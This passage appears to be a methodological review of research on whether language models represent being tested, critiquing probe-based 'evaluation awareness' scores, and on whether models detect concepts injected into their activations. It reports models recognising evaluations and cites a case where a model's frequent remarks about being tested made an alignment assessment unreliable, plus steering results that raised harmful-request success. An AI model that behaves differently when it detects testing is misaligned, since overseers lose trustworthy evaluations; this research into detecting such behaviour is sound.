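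> 2 × 0.776 / (1 + 0.776) = 0.874

So each framing does produce its own pattern of scores on these four models. The check doesn't show that a fifth model would fit the pattern, because both halves use the same four models. For that question, the p-value of 0.06 is still the relevant result. The check undermines comparisons of models that use a single framing, but it doesn't establish 36 different scaling laws.

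Noël repeated the exercise on two other model families. The correlation ranged from −0.62 to nearly +1 on six Qwen3 models, and from −0.84 to nearly +1 on four OLMo-2 models. The trend was positive for two thirds of the framing pairs on Qwen3 and 83 per cent on OLMo-2. The score may really tend to rise with size in those families, but a researcher using only one framing pair would still have had about a one in three chance of finding the opposite on Qwen3, and one in six on OLMo-2.

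The directions also depend on the framing. When Noël built the direction for the same framing pair from two separate halves of the tasks, the two results were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Directions from different framing pairs were only partly similar, with an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees, so a direction from one framing is a poor substitute for a direction from another.

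### How much of the score belongs to the model

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for measurements that depend on how they are taken, such as exam marks that depend on the examiner. The theory splits the variation in a set of scores by source. The thing being compared is the *object of measurement*, and the choices made in measuring it are *facets*. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for example, the object is a person, and the facets are the raters, the type of task and the individual items. In the study of test awareness, the object is the model, and the facets are the framing and the scoring prompts.

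A facet such as framing can affect scores in two ways. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.16 under one framing. If they score 0.24 and 0.20 under a second framing, both scores rise by 0.04 and A's lead is unchanged. This kind of variation doesn't affect a comparison in which every model gets the same framing. But if they score 0.16 and 0.20 under the second framing, the order reverses and the two models have the same average. This is an *interaction* between model and framing, and it makes a comparison under either framing alone misleading.

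To separate these sources, the researcher measures every model under every framing and on every block of scoring prompts. The variation between the models' overall averages, after allowing for noise, is the part due to the models. Noël found that this was 0.8 per cent of the total variation for the four Qwen2.5 models. Even the ranking of the models differed greatly between framings, with agreement of 0.066 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In Manek's published results, the highest and lowest scores among these four models differ by 0.102, but the difference is only 0.023 after averaging over the 36 framing pairs.

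The theory also gives the reliability of a planned comparison, meaning the share of the variation in the models' measured scores that reflects real differences between them:

> reliability = M / [ M + F/k + T/n + R/(k × n) ]

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction between model and framing, T is the variance from the interaction between model and scoring prompts, and R is the remaining variance. The comparison uses k framings and n blocks of scoring prompts. Differences that affect all models equally don't appear, because they don't change the ranking.

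Noël divided the 400 prompts into four blocks. Working back from the published reliabilities and setting M to 1, F comes to about 46, T/n to about 0.85 and R/n to about 8. With one framing, the formula gives

> 1 / (1 + 46 + 0.85 + 8) = 0.018

so less than 2 per cent of the variation in measured scores reflects the models. An unlimited supply of scoring prompts would remove the last two terms but leave the 46, and the reliability would rise only to 1/47, or 0.021. Adding framings reduces the 46 itself. With nine framings, the formula gives

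> 1 / (1 + 46/9 + 0.85 + 8/9) = 0.13

This is seven times better but still poor, since researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. Even with unlimited framings, the reliability would reach only 0.54, because the scoring prompts would then be the main source of error.

Noël nevertheless says about nine framings are needed to reach 0.80, a figure that assumes the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. In the units used here, M would have to be about 27 instead of 1. This assumption is generous because the published scores come from a single set of prompts, so they include the interaction that the extra framings are meant to average out. On OLMo-2, where the models differed more, the measured variances gave a similar estimate of ten framings, but it was based on only four models. Nine is best treated as a minimum, and a researcher comparing models that are nearly alike may need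 far more framings or may not be able to rank them at all.

### Choices that the papers leave out

Noël varied choices other than framing by writing 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published description. The versions differed in which layers they took the maximum over, whether they counted blank tokens in the average, whether they cut long prompts short, and which invisible characters marked the end of a line. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the total variance, more than any other single source. During the project, a file conversion changed the line endings and therefore how the model split the prompts into tokens. This alone reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

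The original studies show the same sensitivity. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates, which mark where the user's message begins and ends, on one model with 20 billion weights. The developer's template gave a much higher score than the other two. Using the developer's template is reasonable, but a model's score then partly reflects how well its template suits the probe. Manek's published code contains two ways of formatting the prompts and no record of which one produced the results.

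Two of the published score files have the layer and prompt axes in the opposite order from the rest. Noël could reproduce the published figure only by leaving the axes as they were, and found that the sign of the published trend with model size depends on whether the axes in those two files should be swapped to match the others. Nobody would have known about this if the files had stayed private.

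### Prompts that word counts can sort

All of these scores use the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions about a model's situation. The others are real requests from users, such as one for a lecture on a project-planning method. The two groups therefore differ in much more than whether someone is testing the model.

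As an input-only baseline, Noël trained a classifier on counts of 725 words. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts held out from training. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write", "message" and "me" to ordinary use. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. A direction that responds to multiple-choice formatting could therefore score well without any connection to being tested. The result doesn't show that counting words beats reading activations, because the classifier was trained on labeled prompts from this dataset and the probes weren't.

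A probe trained to detect tests can respond to their formatting instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then had another language model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of these rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the structure, had almost no effect.

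When Devbunova trained the probe on both formats for both labels, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent, and the probe correctly classified all the conversational test items. The probe may be detecting context, but it may instead have learned what people in one collection of chats tend to ask about, because all the requests labelled as ordinary use came from that collection and the rewritten ones kept their content. Testing it on requests from another source would help to distinguish between these explanations.

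### Directions with no content

Noël adapted the control task to measure how high a direction unrelated to testing would score. For each pair of answers used to build the direction, a coin toss determines which one counts as the test. Averaging the differences then gives a direction built from the same activations but with meaningless labels. This direction goes through the same search over layers, and repeating the procedure 200 times shows how much its score varies.

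These content-free directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent of Manek's published values across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats. They scored higher than the real direction in two of the eight cases, both with the 7-billion-parameter model. Its published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

Whether the smallest model clearly beats the content-free directions depends on the format. Its published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the content-free average with one format (0.148) and practically equal to it with the other (0.206). Under each format, at least one of the four models beat the content-free directions by two standard deviations, but no model did so under both.

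A control using random directions seems to show the opposite. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six models with 7 to 49 billion weights and found a best-layer AUROC above 0.7 in each. They also tested random directions, which averaged about 0.5 at every layer, and concluded that the separation was specific to test awareness.

The two results are compatible because random directions are guaranteed to have an average AUROC near 0.5, however easy the two groups of prompts are to separate. Any direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and if one has an AUROC of 0.62, the other has 0.38. The published score for test awareness is the distance from 0.5, which is 0.12 for both, taken at the best of several dozen layers. On the Qwen2.5 models, a random direction at a single layer was about 0.10 from 0.5 on average, so it is unsurprising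 that the best layer often reached 0.2.

The spread of the random directions would be more informative than their average. Heidari and colleagues report a small spread, which would support their result if each value came from one direction, but they don't make clear whether they averaged several directions first. They also used other prompts and read only the last token, so their data may really be harder for a random direction to separate. Searching for the best layer for each random direction, in the same way as for the real one, would test this.

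### The shift in depth

Manek's claim about depth relies on identifying a single best layer in each model, which is hard when many layers score nearly the same. If layer 2 has an AUROC of 0.730 and layer 30 has 0.728, changing a few prompts can move the "best" layer from one end of the model to the other while the top score hardly changes.

Noël tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the 400 prompts. The best layer typically moved across 26 per cent of the model's depth, and in the worst case across 83 per cent. The data therefore can't locate the best layer precisely enough to show that it shifts with model size. It may still shift, but a study would have to report the range of plausible best layers for each model to show it.

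In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) independently applied the same kind of probe to 36 model variants, using a subset of the same scoring prompts. For the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, Manek had found the best layer almost at the end, but Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4 of 41, in both the base version and the version trained to follow instructions. For the two Llama 3.2 models, the best layers and scores from the two studies match closely, so the method isn't always this unstable.

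The decline in Gemma 2 doesn't reproduce well either. Manek's AUROC fell from 0.756 in the 2-billion-weight model to 0.660 in the 9-billion-weight one. Nayan and colleagues found that it rose, from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base versions and from 0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-trained ones.

### The rise with size

The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported has held up better, though the test was easier. Noël calculated a correlation of 0.600 between their scores and model size. With 15 models, the p-value is about 0.02 if the models are treated as independent, and size accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in scores. Larger models have more layers, and searching more layers produces a higher maximum by chance, which could inflate the correlation. Noël estimated this effect for each model and subtracted it, which lowered the correlation only to 0.561.

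Noël could apply only that correction. Content-free directions might explain much more of the scores, but testing them would require rerunning all 15 models, including one with 70 billion weights. No one has repeated the measurement on these models with other framings either. The result held up when checked for one known problem, but the checks that most undermined the Qwen2.5 scores have yet to be done.

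Chaudhary and colleagues removed the Qwen family from their main analysis, partly because its scores didn't rise with size, and suggested that those models had seen test questions during training. Removing a family that doesn't fit a trend makes the trend look more general than it is. The paper gives a total of 15 models but names only ten in its four main families, so the total may include some Qwen models.

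The evidence for contamination is weak, though the suspicion is reasonable. Manek gave models the first 60 per cent of scoring prompts and found no sign that any model could complete the rest from memory. Noël points out that if small Qwen models owed their high scores to what they had seen in training, they should score highly under any framing, but they outscored the larger ones under only 18 of the 36 framing pairs.

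The larger set of 36 variants does not support a rise with model size. The correlation between the best-layer AUROCs that Nayan and colleagues report and the logarithm of size is about −0.05. They only probed models up to 14 billion weights, so a rise that begins above that size would not show. Many of the 36 variants are also pairs of versions of the same model, so there are fewer than 36 independent data points. But a trend meant to allow forecasts should be visible between 0.5 and 14 billion weights.

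Even if probe scores rise reliably with model size, the rise might not be specific to test awareness. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes for six other properties, including whether a statement is true and whether a request is harmful, on 20 models from five families. Probes worked better on larger models. For true and false statements, the AUROC rose from 0.82 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to 0.944 in one with 72 billion. Test awareness scores may therefore rise only because larger models' activations are easier to read. However, Wu and Wei trained their probes on up to a million labelled examples of the same kind as the test data, so their results may not carry over to directions built from 203 pairs and applied to different kinds of prompts. Researchers could check by measuring an unrelated property in the same models with the same method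 and seeing whether test awareness scores rise faster.

Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two original studies to framing, because both of their correlations fall inside the range that the 36 framing pairs produced. This doesn't follow, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would contain almost any result, and the two studies took their prompt pairs from the same published set. They used different models, and perhaps different chat templates and processing, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Neither original correlation is strong enough for the disagreement to need much explanation.

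### Limits of the reanalysis

Noël's central figures come from four small models in one family. With so few models, the estimate of how much they differ is very uncertain. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance on Qwen2.5, 3.2 per cent on Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent on OLMo-2, where the reliability of a single framing was about 0.26. In all three families, the interaction between model and framing accounted for more of the variance than differences between models did, so the warning against using one framing is better supported than any particular figure.

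Noël also wrote all 12 framings alone, and we don't know how well they represent the wordings that other researchers would choose. The framings are paragraphs placed around a task, whereas the original studies used short questions and answers. Directions built from these two kinds of prompt behave differently. One task was enough to recover a framing's direction almost perfectly, but a single pair from the published set gave a direction with a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set. The original recipe may therefore be more or less sensitive to framing.

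Noël discloses that this analysis also involved some flexible choices. In an early version, the framings' trends counted as stable if their signs agreed between the two halves of the prompts at least 75 per cent of the time. They agreed 70 per cent of the time. Noël then applied a new threshold to only the steepest trends, which changed the verdict. The final version drops that criterion and relies on the correlation between slopes. The correlation is the better measure, because the sign of a nearly flat trend is bound to be unstable, but the result would be more convincing if someone else repeated the analysis with a plan fixed in advance.

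### Do models represent being tested?

The reanalysis evaluates a way of measuring test awareness and doesn't show that models lack it. There is separate evidence, which doesn't depend on probes, that some models have it. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model frequently wrote that it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

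Asking models directly also gives some evidence of how test awareness varies with size. Nayan and colleagues had 37 models with up to 32 billion weights judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this ability also depended on format. On Devbunova's prompts, where format and purpose vary separately, two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 fell to about 0.5, which is chance. The correlation between models' scores on transcripts and their probe scores was −0.11, so at least one of the two is a poor measure of awareness, or they measure different things.

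Interventions are a better way to find out whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues added a test-awareness direction at three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's AUROC for recognising tests fell from 0.676 to 0.552, compared with 0.685 when they added a random direction of the same strength. On a separate set of 200 harmful requests, adding the test-awareness direction raised the share that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, while the random direction lowered it by 2.5 points.

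Subtracting the direction instead gave a less clear comparison. The AUROC for recognising tests fell to 0.601, but subtracting the random direction lowered it almost as much, to 0.608, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model at three layers at once. The result with harmful requests is harder to explain that way, which suggests that the direction carries something the model uses. Determining whether that is a sense of being tested or a response to prompts that look like exam questions would require an intervention that separates the two, for instance with directions built from Devbunova's four kinds of prompt.

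## Whether models notice concepts injected into their activations

In the test-awareness experiments, researchers added a direction to a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. Researchers can also add a direction and ask the model whether it detects anything. They then know the correct answer, which they rarely do when a model describes its own internal states.

The best-known experiment on whether models notice injected concepts is in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in October 2025), which tested Anthropic's Claude models. When asked whether they noticed an injected concept, some models sometimes answered "yes" and named the right one. But an injection changes the same activations that produce the answer, so a "yes" could be a side effect of the injection rather than a detection. An evaluator has to rule this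 out before asking what the model detected.

### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

Lindsey picked 50 words at random, including "bread", "oceans" and "secrecy". To get a concept vector for each word, Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words.

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a concept vector from just before this question until the end of the reply. Control trials had no added vector.

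Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. Requiring the claim to come first excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

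Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models tested, succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the nine models produced a false detection in 100 control trials, which puts the false positive rate below about 3 per cent. Weak injections usually had no visible effect, and very strong ones produced garbled text. In one failed trial, the reply to an injection of "oceans" was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

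Since Lindsey searched over layers and strengths and reported the best combination, the 20 per cent success rate is probably a little too high. The search can't have created the whole effect, because a model is very unlikely to name the right word by luck. In a later experiment on a different model, the success rate fell from 38 per cent on the 50 concepts used to choose the layer and strength to 33 per cent on 100 others. Sampling error may matter more, since with 50 trials a rate of 20 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to 33 per cent.

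Whether the model gives false positives depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, it answered yes 20 per cent of the time with no injection and 42 per cent of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had detected the concept.

### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey tested the simplest alternative explanation, that injection pushes every answer towards "yes", by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The model didn't say "yes" more often. Lindsey also injected random directions, which had to be about four times as strong before the model claimed to detect anything, and even then it did in only 9 of 100 trials.

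Counting answers can hide a large push, though. A model gives every possible next word a logit, and its preference between two answers depends on the gap:

> gap = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

If we ignore all other words, the chance of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). Suppose an injection adds 4 to the gap for every question.

| Gap before | Chance of "yes" before | Gap after | Chance of "yes" after |
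| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.25% |
| −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |

"Is the Earth flat?" might start at −10 and a question about injected thoughts at −2. The same push would reverse the second answer but not the first. A researcher who counted only the answers would conclude that the injection had affected only the question about thoughts.

This could have happened with Claude. A false positive rate below 3 per cent means that the gap for the detection question was below about −3.5. Saying "yes" a fifth of the time requires a gap of −1.4, so a push of little more than 2 could be enough. For a question that starts at −10, the same push would raise the chance of "yes" from 0.005 to about 0.03 per cent, an increase that Lindsey's control would almost certainly miss. If the detection question started much lower, the push would have to be larger and the control would be more likely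 to reveal it. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the gaps.

*Detecting the Disturbance* by Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), first posted in December 2025, measured the gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. They injected a concept into one sentence of the prompt and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the gap was −3.96. They counted any rise above this as a detection, and by that measure the model was up to 97.3 per cent accurate. At the injection layer and strength that gave this accuracy, the gap rose by 3.19 on average, to −0.77, where the model would still say "yes" only about a third of the time.

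Hahami and colleagues then used the same injections with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the same layer and strength, the gap rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. From layer 8 onwards, the injections shifted answers slightly towards "no", by about the same amount for both kinds of question. In this model, the answer to the detection question therefore gives no more information about the injection than an answer about breathing underwater does.

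The post *Introspection or confusion?* describes the same pattern in a Mistral model with 22 billion weights and in several smaller models. As the injection got stronger, the gap for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" rose along with the gap for the detection question. A commenter who repeated the test on Gemma 2 models found that the answers to the two questions moved together for some concepts, but for others only the answer to the detection question moved towards "yes". The second pattern was more common in the 27-billion-weight model, so larger models may differ.

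### A pull towards uncertainty

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post from 2026, compares detection and factual questions in 14 open models from five families. It uses 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths per model. The score is

> score = rise in the gap for the detection question − rise in the gap for factual questions

A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The mean score was +0.013, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163.

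The mean is a poor summary because some models had large effects in opposite directions. The score was +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and +3.27 for a Llama model with 3 billion, but −2.79 for an OLMo model with 7 billion and −2.83 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. The interval is also too narrow to support conclusions about open models in general. Treating the 14 models as a sample of open models would widen it to at least −1 to +1, because these four scores are so far apart.

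The post proposes that the large scores arise because injection pulls every gap towards zero, making the model less certain of any answer. Suppose an injection halves every gap. If the detection question starts at −12 and the factual questions at −8, the gaps rise by 6 and 4, and the score is +2. If the starting points are swapped, the score is −2. Both scores come from the starting gaps and are unrelated to detection. In the post's data, the starting gap predicts much of the shift, and questions that started with a confident "no" moved furthest towards "yes".

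A general push towards "yes" would also shift the answers to those questions, so the post reverses them. A model is normally confident that the answer to "Is the Earth round?" is "yes", so a push towards "yes" would raise its confidence and a pull towards uncertainty would lower it. The detection question becomes "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", and a model that detects injections should move towards "no".

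The results were mixed. In Qwen models with 8 and 235 billion weights and a Gemma model with 27 billion, the factual answers moved towards "no", as the pull predicts. In the smallest Gemma model, all the answers moved towards "yes". A Qwen model with 14 billion weights became much more likely to say that an injection trial was a control trial. A Mistral model with 123 billion weights moved towards "no" on the detection question but not on the factual ones. Detection would produce this pattern, but one such model in 14 could easily be a coincidence. The post reports that most of the irregularities disappear when one plots individual questions by their starting gap instead of averaging over each model.

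In another test, the researcher asks the model whether it detects an injected thought about a named concept, such as "oceans", after injecting either that concept or an unrelated one, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that the answers don't depend on the concept. It is weaker evidence that the models can't detect injections, because a model that could tell only that something had changed would also respond the same way to both.

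The post also offers an explanation for replies that name the right concept. The vector is still active while the model writes, so once the reply begins "Yes, the thought is about", the injected word is a likely continuation. If so, Lindsey's requirement that the model name the concept does little to rule out an accidental "yes". Lindsey tested a related possibility, that the model claims a detection because this is the easiest way to mention the injected word. One version of the prompt instructed the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word either way. Opus 4.1 still claimed detections on 18 per cent of trials.

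### Injecting only into earlier text

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the timing of the injection. They injected a concept only while a Qwen model with 32 billion weights processed the first message and a fixed reply. They then stopped the injection, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in that reply, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. A language model stores some results for each position and uses them when it processes later text, so any effect of the injection had to come through these stored results.

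With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. A second prompt included a document that explains how information from earlier text can reach later text and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The document therefore raised detection by 39.6 percentage points and false positives by 0.6.

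The document did more than make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. With the plain prompt, the injection raised the logit gap by about 0.4. With the document, the probability of "yes" started at 0.8 per cent, and the same rise would have taken it only to 1.2 per cent. It reached 39.9 per cent, which requires a rise of 4.4. Filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect.

A 4.4-point push towards "yes" on every question should be obvious where the model is undecided, since it would raise the probability of "yes" from 50 per cent to almost 99. On six such questions, including whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the average probability moved by at most 8 percentage points. This test is much more informative than the control with obvious factual questions, which moved by less than 0.2 points, because a large push could go unnoticed on those questions. The test assumes that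 opposite movements on different questions didn't cancel out in the average.

The shifts on four questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are harder to explain away. The probability of "yes" on these questions moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts it moved more than on the detection question. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. So not every disturbance produces a "yes", but injected concepts can also change answers to questions unrelated to injection.

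A pull towards uncertainty can explain some of these results but not all of them. It can raise the probability of "yes" to 50 per cent at most. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so a pull alone can't produce an accuracy above 75 per cent. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights reached 88.6 per cent with the informative document, so it must have given "yes" a probability of at least 77 per cent after an injection, which is more than growing uncertainty alone could produce.

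In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, by contrast, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2 per cent without any document to 37.9 per cent, mainly because the model then said "yes" 97 per cent of the time with no injection. These figures imply that the injection lowered "yes" to about 73 per cent, making a confident "yes" less confident, as expected from the pull. The informative document is therefore not a general way to reveal detection, and the 39.9 per cent result comes from one model and one of 24 prompts. Across those prompts, the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy ranged from about chance to 84 per cent.

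Pearson-Vogel objected in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?* that the post's code keeps the vector active while the model answers, which adds noise to the logits and makes the injected word more likely. Injecting only into earlier text avoids both problems. The objection is fair, and the post's results don't transfer directly to that design. But a later experiment suggests that injecting during the reply isn't what makes the model say it detects an injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) stopped the injection at the end of the question, and a large Qwen model still claimed detections nearly as often as before. The injection still covered the question, so injecting during the question may matter more than injecting during the reply.

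### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

With the plain prompt, the Qwen model almost always answers "no", and the injection changes this by only a tenth of a percentage point. In a post about their paper, Pearson-Vogel (vgel), Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a shift this small is evidence if it occurs only with an injection. Some part of the model must then be responding to the injection, even if other parts outweigh that response.

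They looked for this with the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64. The difference between injection and control trials appeared at about layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent under the better prompts. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

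Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in two larger models on trials where the models answered "no". After an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as on control trials, and the late layers reversed this. On unrelated factual questions, the injections mostly made "no" more likely in the middle layers. This comparison is better evidence than the rise in "yes" alone, because a general push towards "yes" should have affected both kinds of question.

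Neither study identifies what lowers the signal in the last layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have discouraged claims about inner states, or that such claims are unlikely continuations of ordinary text. The logit lens applies the final conversion step to earlier layers, which the model itself never does. A high reading for "yes" at layer 60 therefore shows only that the activation there resembles one that would produce "yes", not that the model reached an answer and then suppressed it.

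### Questions about hands, cows and other models

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. The table shows how often the models claimed to detect an injected concept, averaged over injection strengths and excluding garbled or irrelevant replies.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
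| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% (layer 80) | 53.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (layer 70) | 31.7% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

With so few control trials, the true false positive rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 per cent. The highest detection rates are far above these limits, but the lowest are below them and may only reflect false positives.

The researchers asked 20 unrelated questions under injection, 750 times each. Most answers stayed "no". In three cases, a model had said "yes" without an injection, and under injection the share of "yes" answers was 54, 52 and 30 per cent. This is consistent with injection making the models less certain, but the researchers had asked each question only once without an injection, so the models may have been unsure to begin with.

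Questions with the same format as the detection test were more revealing. One prompt told the model that the researcher would give it the sensation of having hands on half of the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. With injections at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen answered "yes" 29 per cent of the time. Another prompt asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and Qwen answered "yes" 16.3 per cent of the time. Without an injection, it always answered "no" to the cow question.

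An injection combined with this format can therefore produce a false "yes" quite often. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the detection question produced more "yes" answers than any of these controls at the layers they focus on. But the margin is less impressive in logits. A "yes" rate of 54 per cent corresponds to a gap between the "yes" and "no" logits that is only about 1 higher than at 29 per cent, and 1.8 higher than at 16.3 per cent. If the model finds it somewhat more plausible before injection that a researcher has injected a thought than that it has hands, an equal push towards "yes" on both questions could produce the same margin. Comparing the gaps before and after injection for these questions would show whether this explains the result.

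In the control that raised the most doubt, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the detection test and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the model in the transcript. The model answering has no evidence about this, yet at many layers an injection into its own activations made it say "yes" as often as when it was asked about itself. A "yes" at those layers is therefore poor evidence that a model detected the injection.

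At some early layers, the models said "yes" much more often about themselves than about another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this as evidence that models access their own states directly instead of inferring them. They later withdrew that interpretation. The prompt about another model was much longer because it contained a transcript, so they wrote equally long prompts in which the transcript was about the model itself. With these prompts, Qwen said "yes" about itself at the early layers about as rarely as it did about another model, so the original difference probably came from prompt length.

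The researchers also tried a short prompt about another model, called "Chat". The model answered "yes" much more often than with the long prompt, though in many cases still less often than when asked about itself. This remaining difference partly supports the original reading, but the prompt needs an unusual third speaker in the conversation, and the researchers say they are less confident than before.

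*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post from 2026, reports no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 control trials with the same Llama model. Part of the disagreement comes from scoring, because the post used Lindsey's four conditions, while Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates count any coherent claim of a detection. The post also tested only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, on a compressed version of the model. Many trials of two concepts are weak evidence about the rest if some concepts never work. In a different model that does report injections, 80 of 150 concepts failed in all five attempts, so there is a 28 per cent chance that two concepts picked at random would both be ones that always failed.

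Results from these open models can't show what happened in Claude. In comments on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the person who wrote it and the person who wrote *Introspection or entropy?* agree that the decisive step would be to run the mismatched-concept test on Claude, which only Anthropic can do.

### Repeats on newer models

Several replications from the second half of 2026 have better controls. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) first checks that its procedure can register detections by testing it on a model that researchers had trained to report injections. It measures performance with d′, which converts the detection rate and the false positive rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. The trained model scored 5.15, equivalent to detecting 99.5 per cent of injections with 0.5 per cent false positives,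 so a flaw in the procedure is unlikely to explain a low score for another model.

d′ corrects for a model that says "yes" too readily in general, because such a model also does so on control trials. It can't correct for an injection that makes the model more likely to say "yes" to questions in general, because control trials have no injection. Correcting for that effect requires asking the model other yes-or-no questions under the same injection.

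Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that accept both images and text. They injected concepts only while the model generated its reply, so the injection did not affect how it processed the question. The image in these trials was plain grey. The last column also includes trials with pictures of objects.

| Model | "Yes" to an injected concept | "Yes" to a random direction | "Yes" with no injection |
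| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 0 of 151 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 1 of 151 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 28 of 151 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0 of 51 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 150 of 151 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0 of 151 |

LLaVA says "yes" to random directions almost as often as to concepts, so its "yes" mostly indicates that something disturbed it. Gemma's result is the strongest. It had only three false positives in a larger set of 972 control trials, and it said "yes" to 45 per cent of 100 concepts that weren't used to choose the layer and strength. Injections also never made it say "yes" to any of 100 false factual questions. But this control again counts only answers, so injections could still push Gemma equally towards "yes" on both kinds of question, without changing its factual answers if "no" started further ahead there.

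The low false positive rate depended on the wording of the prompt. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paraphrased it, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of the pictures of objects, although they had injected nothing. The supposed thoughts were associations with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL did the same with the original prompt. Gemma's rate of detecting real injections fell from 44.7 to 15.3 per cent when a picture of an unrelated object replaced the grey image.

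### Which sentence received the injection?

A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* suggested injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which sentence it was, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. An injection that made the model more likely to say "yes" wouldn't favour any one sentence, and one that made it more uncertain would only make its choice more random.

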